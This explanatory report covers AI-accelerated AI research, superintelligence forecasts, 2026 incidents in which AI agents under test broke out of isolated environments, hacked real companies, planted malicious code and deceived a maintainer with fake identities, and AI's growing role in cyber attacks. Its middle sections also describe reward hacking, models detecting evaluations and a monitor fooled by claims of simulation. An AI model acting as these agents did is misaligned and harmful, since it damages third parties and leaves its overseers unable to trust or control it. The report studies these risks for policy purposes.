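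Progress would then keep accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the following one by a third. The generations take 12 months, 8 months, a little over 5 months and so on, and the total never passes 36 months. Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but AI could advance a great deal in the third year before that happened. If the problems get harder as fast as AI improves, every generation takes 12 months and progress stays steady, even with machines doing all the work.

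The best evidence that the early steps have begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

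The estimate is shaky. It relies on an index that combines scores from many tests, and the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the index. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

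In September, OpenAI said that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR (2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. AI is speeding up AI research, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

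### What might slow it down

The slowest parts of a research project limit how much the whole project can speed up. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%. If AI made the coding ten times faster, the whole project would go only about 2.2 times faster. Even instant coding would make it just 2.5 times faster.

An AI agent can design a thousand experiments overnight, but running them requires computing power, and the factories that make the chips take years to build. Training a frontier model can also occupy a data centre for months, and small trials don't always predict how a large model will behave.

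METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training doesn't explain the recent acceleration. This counts against the idea that computing power already limits the pace, though it could do so later, once AI has sped up everything else. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

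Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, may be harder to automate than coding. It includes knowing which ideas deserve months of work and scarce chips. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the answer immediately, but nobody can grade a research direction until long afterwards.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026) by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below chance.

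With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% around 95% of the time. The rerun therefore doesn't show that models' judgement got worse, and the original 60% was barely distinguishable from luck. But newer models did no better on this test, while models in general were improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

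Poor judgement about which ideas to test might slow AI research without stopping it. If experiments come to need little enough compute, a system with mediocre judgement can try a hundred ideas and keep the few that work. That won't help when each idea needs a full-scale training run, so poor judgement makes a chip shortage worse.

### The forecasters who expect it soon

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, publishes the most detailed forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimate was somewhat later.

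The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, thought there was an even chance that AI would replace a leading company's programmers by late 2029. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for replacing programmers up to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

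METR's findings at Anthropic then prompted a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be at or just short of superintelligence.

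They reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent trends linearly or exponentially gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their own model of AI progress, which allows for AI speeding up research, and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave a middle date of February 2027. Adding an estimate of the smaller speed-up in May made that date later.

In August, the group's most aggressive model run gave less than a 4% chance to the amount of acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. The group concludes that the model was wrong, and warns that it wrote the new forecast quickly and may have made errors. The forecast's larger weakness is that its dates depend heavily on one assessment of one company, and most of the best evidence is secret. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3 times rather than 2, in which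 case much of the reason for moving the dates would disappear.

Their record still deserves some weight because they published numbers anyone could check, and events have stayed closer to their 2025 scenario than people who dismissed it as science fiction would have expected. I would treat 2027 as a serious possibility, but not a date to plan everything around.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to come much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate processes, and that the last two can go only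 as fast as human institutions change. They also expected people to stay in control of AI.

So far, the evidence on adoption mostly supports them. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to official figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results METR published on judgement tasks in November were no surprise. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and called for many more.

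But superintelligence could still arrive quickly even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly. Recursive self-improvement requires only a few AI companies to adopt AI, and they are the most eager to do so. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, while an AI company can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger about when AI will transform ordinary life than about when a laboratory might build something dangerous.

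### LeCun and the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts that machines will eventually surpass people but doesn't think language models will lead to that. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. In January 2026, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that language models can't truly reason or plan. He argues that real intelligence needs a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works that lets a system predict what its actions will do. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found a company that builds world models.

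One of his older arguments is that if a model has a probability *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error, it would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct, but it assumes the model can't recover from a mistake. Current agents run their code, see that it fails and try again, which helps explain how they complete tasks that would take a person a day or more.

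LeCun also predicted in March 2025, on the *Big Technology* podcast, that scaled-up language models would have enormous memory and powers of retrieval but would not invent solutions to new problems. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem, was proved with AI in November. In December Anthropic published its model's counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026).

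The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in September that AI's mathematical results from the summer were less original than they looked, in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. Whether or not they were right about those results, their argument doesn't discredit the proofs that followed. Even the 25 Fields Medal winners who criticised AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems.

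LeCun's prediction about new problems was wrong, but his broader claim may still be right, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt does no damage. Running a factory or a military campaign offers no such check, and the judgement tests suggest that skill at proofs doesn't automatically carry over. It would be little comfort if language models turned out to be a dead end, since they could still help researchers find the method that replaces them.

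### Planning without a date

Governments could plausibly face superintelligence anywhere from about 2027 to the late 2030s or beyond. Planning for a date in the middle, such as 2032, would be a mistake, because a government that prepares five years too late may have no chance to catch up, whereas preparing five years too early wastes some money and effort.

The same uncertainty counts against costly measures that make sense only if superintelligence is about to arrive, because a government might have to keep them up for a decade. It makes more sense to start with work that takes a long time and would be useful anyway, such as hiring technical staff, protecting AI companies from theft and planning for serious AI failures. More expensive measures can wait for agreed warning signs, such as models that match experts at choosing research projects, or several companies showing a large speed-up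 that outsiders can verify.

A government can only watch for such signs if it can see the evidence, much of which belongs to the companies. METR saw Anthropic's internal data by invitation and could not publish the most informative parts. Legal powers to inspect companies' internal data would reduce the uncertainty more than another public forecast would. If such a law takes three years to pass and come into force, a government that wants those powers by the end of 2029 has to start now. The powers would still be useful if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2040.

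## Have AI systems already acted outside their operators' control?

Yes, AI agents under test have attacked outsiders' computer systems or tried to deceive real people without being told to. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed such behaviour in the summer of 2026. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, described the pattern in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. In each case the operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its surroundings, and left it to work for hours or days. The agent decided on its own how to do the task.

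The tasks were hacking exercises, which developers use to find out how much damage a model could do. In the usual format, capture-the-flag, the agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments with no internet access. Instead they broke out, set up a message board to share discoveries, and searched other companies' computers for the answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

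The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

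The difficulty of the tasks helps explain why. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

Some agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and left. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

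One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security staff began tracing the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs, and it reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

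Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

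In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public site that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected in the cases it reported first. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

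### AISI's own test

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

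In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance.

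AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

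OpenAI revealed two further escapes on the day AISI's findings came out (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*), and Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that drew on Axios's reporting. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the episodes were trivial.

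### Testing accident or warning?

The reassuring reading of these incidents starts with the conditions in which they occurred. Narayan told Parliament that every one arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He said that existing good security practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented them. Constellation Research took a similar view of AISI's test in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, saying that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but that it is easy to set them up to attack.

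OpenAI's follow-up work supports this reading. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software for monitoring agents' reasoning, but was not running it on the tests in which the agents breached Hugging Face. It calculates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

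Others saw the incidents as confirming earlier predictions. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes the OpenAI case as "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than its author had expected. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". UK Defence Journal reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, spoke of human-like deceptive behaviour.

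Narayan also told Parliament that the organisations the agents got into had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions. This is consistent with his claim that the testers could have contained the agents by taking ordinary precautions.

"Almost certainly" is a fair judgement if somebody actually takes the precautions. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI know more about these dangers than nearly anyone else who uses AI agents, and all three left gaps in their precautions. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment beforehand, but its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A typical business has far less expertise, although it also has no reason to switch off a model's safety filters and tell it to hack something.

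None of the incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could stop the agents once they noticed. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. On the three-level scale that Uuk and colleagues relay, most were deviations, the lowest level. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to the middle level, bounded loss of control, because it lasted days and reached another company's systems.

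### "It's only a simulation"

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated. Developers can read this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, because the model writes it out before acting. Anthropic accepted the explanation at first. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they were offline.

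Anthropic later withdrew that judgement after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

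AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it responded that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's notes mention a simulation.

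That advice is sensible, but a rebuilt test is still a simulation. In Anthropic's replication, its newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure that they would have done the same to a real company.

### Better scores from newer models

Most tests of dangerous ability measure what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation checks whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, as AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains. After the summer, developers built evaluations around the incidents.

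In one of Anthropic's tests, a hacking task could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was also the most willing of the models tested to probe or break the boundary of its isolated environment when a task required it. Anthropic still finds the newer models' rates concerning, but is unsure how much its test set-up affected them.

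A fall from 80% to 30% is a big improvement if the newer models behave the same way outside the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models do better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models' training may have improved, or the models may be detecting the test. Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation, because adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate.

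When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI published this finding in December with its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Only about 4% of cases therefore showed how the model behaves when it doesn't visibly consider that possibility. Even in those cases, the model may have considered it, since models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. OpenAI reports the same problem with its own newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

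A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving well because of that suspicion. A model that suspects a test everywhere might also behave well everywhere, including in ordinary use. Suspicion gives a model a reason to be honest if it thinks someone is checking its honesty, but it can also make behaviour worse, because a model that thinks its target is fake has a reason to attack it. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems, it believed they were fake, or at least gave that as an excuse.

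The 96% figure is therefore a reason to give good results less weight, but not to ignore them. A low rate of misbehaviour still rules out the recklessness that Mythos 5 showed when it misbehaved despite suspecting that testers were watching. It is much weaker evidence that a model wouldn't misbehave once it was sure nobody was checking.

Testers can partly overcome the problem by watching models at work. This depends on monitors, which are often AI models themselves, and on the watched models recording their reasoning honestly. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another monitor, which reviews the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. AISI's December findings indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.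 *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores each attempt. A model may learn to score well without doing what its users want, as the agent with the bucket over its head did. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, meaning that an agent completes a task in an unintended way to earn more reward or earn it more easily.

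Most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but OpenAI has seen them grow more complex as models improve. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it into its submission and earned a high reward. Its reasoning beforehand included the question of whether this was allowed.

The same tendency helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face lasted so long. Most of the agents had already got the correct flag by cheating. Some had read in a published description of the exercise that the grader would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. As a result, many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and the attack earned them no extra points.

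The agents were trying to satisfy a grader that existed only in the published version of the test. This makes reward-seeking harder to control, because correcting the real grader may not help if the model's behavior is based on an inaccurate representation of it. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then rewarded it. OpenAI is now adding graders that assess how a model completes a task and reward it for stopping when a task is impossible.

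### From today's agents to superintelligence

People who fear superintelligence see the incidents as early, mild examples of what they expect from it. Nobody gave the agents malicious aims. They had a goal, met an obstacle, and gathered access and credentials that would help them get past it, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks to collect whatever might be useful to the group.

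The task was hacking, which weakens this as support for the theory. Hacking exercises reward gaining access and credentials, so an agent that collects them may only be doing what it was trained to do. It would be much stronger evidence if a model seized servers during an unrelated task, such as preparing a tax return. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had any goal beyond its assigned task, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to solve the challenge.

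The incidents are stronger evidence in a narrower dispute, over whether language models' knowledge of what people value will restrain them. Thorstad expects it to, while Rendall and colleagues reply that a system can have that knowledge and not act on it. Some agents recognised an attack as unauthorised and carried on, or said that it would hurt real people and launched it anyway, which is good evidence for that reply. But the incidents don't refute Thorstad's larger point, because breaking into a company to pass a test is far less extreme than accepting the ruin of humanity, and some of the agents refused.

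These incidents are stronger evidence of danger if they would have been unlikely in a world where superintelligence turns out safe. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape control, and that incidents like these were 95% likely if it would. If they thought the incidents were also 70% likely if it wouldn't, because any hacking agent with an internet connection will sometimes go too far, their estimate should rise only to about 13%. If they thought the incidents were just 20% likely in that case, it should rise to about 35%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how two careful people can read the same reports and end up with very different levels of alarm.

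The gap in ability also limits what can be learned in either direction. A stronger model might understand the limits of its task better, as the recent scores suggest, or it might be better at hiding that it had ignored them. Carlsmith thought that early failures could lead people to correct the problem before it became catastrophic, and some correction has happened. OpenAI suspended some training. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of its work about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Narayan announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government has started planning for agents that cause serious harm. But people can learn from failures in this way only as long as they can detect and survive them.

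The mistakes people made are a more reliable guide to future systems than the behaviour of any one model. OpenAI had a monitor it wasn't using, and a warning in May didn't reach the right people. Anthropic told its models they were offline without making sure they were. AISI admitted it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes are the beginnings of passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system properly, and they don't depend on how intelligent the system is. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to get into Hugging Face, but a more capable system might need much less time.

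## How much do today's AI systems help attackers?

The agents that broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026 did so without instructions, but criminals and hostile states can tell agents to do the same. AI helps them most with cyber attacks, which take place on computers, where an attacker can usually see quickly whether a step has worked. Trials have found that AI helps less with biological weapons, which somebody has to make in a laboratory.

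### AISI's hardest network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path that AISI had planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies.

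According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the test without human help the first time AISI tried them. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
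| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviors it had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three ways the test was easier than a real attack. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. Because of that error, the perfect score may overstate how reliably the models could break into the network AISI had meant to build.

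The absence of defenders probably matters more. In the median run, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder, and the models may not be very good at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. These results are reassuring for a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but less so for a small council that doesn't monitor its network overnight.

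The public version of the model has safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every new wording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, OpenAI applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a whole attack needs a long run of useful answers, not just one. The safeguards slow attackers down and make OpenAI more likely to catch them, but they don't make misuse impossible.

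OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability than for the first, because it is one simulated network rather than many real systems.

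The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and said that a small number of the break-ins had succeeded. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic claimed that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

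Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account of the attack, as Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (November 2025). Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check its claims or look for the same intruders. The hackers had mostly used well-known tools, and few of their attacks had worked. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

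It is also unclear what "80 to 90%" measures. If it is the share of labour done by AI, each hacker could run five to ten times as many attacks, which would be a large gain for a skilled team. A beginner would gain much less, because people still have to choose targets, set up the system and judge the results, and those tasks may be the hardest part.

In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra carried out an entire attack, which makes it easier to believe that AI could do most of one. But that model is more than a year newer than the ones the hackers used, so its success doesn't establish how much Claude did in 2025.

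### More flaws, and more that attackers use

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones for 2026 by 13 November, and that the firm thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

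These totals don't measure harm. Many people who search for flaws want them fixed, and VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws on the list, a share it says has stayed steady.

A steady share of a growing total is still a growing number. Using CVE.ICU's counts for both years:

- 2025: 48,150 × 0.014 = about 674 exploited flaws
- 2026 to mid-November: 97,664 × 0.014 = about 1,367 exploited flaws

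Attackers therefore had roughly twice as many usable flaws, with six weeks of the year left. The number would have stayed level only if the share had fallen to about 0.7%. This calculation counts flaws rather than attacks, and criminals can use a single flaw against thousands of organisations.

Other counts also show exploitation rising, but by different amounts. Google found that it had grown by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a smaller increase, found by the security research group Cisco Talos. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose by 37%. On those figures, the share of published flaws that were exploited fell by about a third.

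Microsoft's monthly updates show that the number of flaws found can far exceed the number attackers exploit. Before June 2026 the company listed about 100 flaws a month. In October it listed 1,415, and attackers had already exploited one of them. That share will probably rise, because criminals can study a fix to work out what it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to consider which flaws attackers are exploiting and which of their own systems are exposed, not only severity scores.

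AI also seems to have helped people find flaws more than it has helped them attack so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher said this in July, when the firm found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. Much of the AI-written attack code that people post online doesn't work. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a posting because it contains no attack code at all. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the world's old code.

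### The rise in attacks since September

The attacks people feared did not appear for much of 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. That month, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

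By late November the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. On 30 November Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other select committees, that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average for the previous half-year. But Burnham didn't give the totals, and the statement would be true if reports rose from 10 in those six months to 11 in November, or from 1,000 to 1,001. Some of the increase may also come from victims getting better at recognising AI, or more willing to report it. The NCSC's account of the tools behind recent incidents suggests that the rise is real, but its size is unknown.

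One of the November attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials took services offline, so people couldn't make or update claims through the website, but regular payments continued. As of 30 November, there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

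Most of the attacks the NCSC describes are far less sophisticated than what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are taking software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences and connecting it to cheap open models, or to commercial models through illegal resellers. The most common tool is Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

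The NCSC found that these tools exploit familiar kinds of weaknesses. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little, so they find forgotten passwords and unprotected connections that a human attacker might have missed for years. They are also easy to detect, though later versions may not be. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly every attack the NCSC has seen.

AI also makes it more dangerous to clean up only part of a break-in. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, saw one AI model exploit a break-in that a different model had begun, which saved it time and money, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. An organisation that closes one hole but leaves the rest of an intruder's work in place may make the next attack easier.

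The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The attack on the benefits system makes that forecast look reasonable, but an attack on a power station might fail.

### Biological weapons

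The best evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from controlled trials. Researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do on harmless or written tasks.

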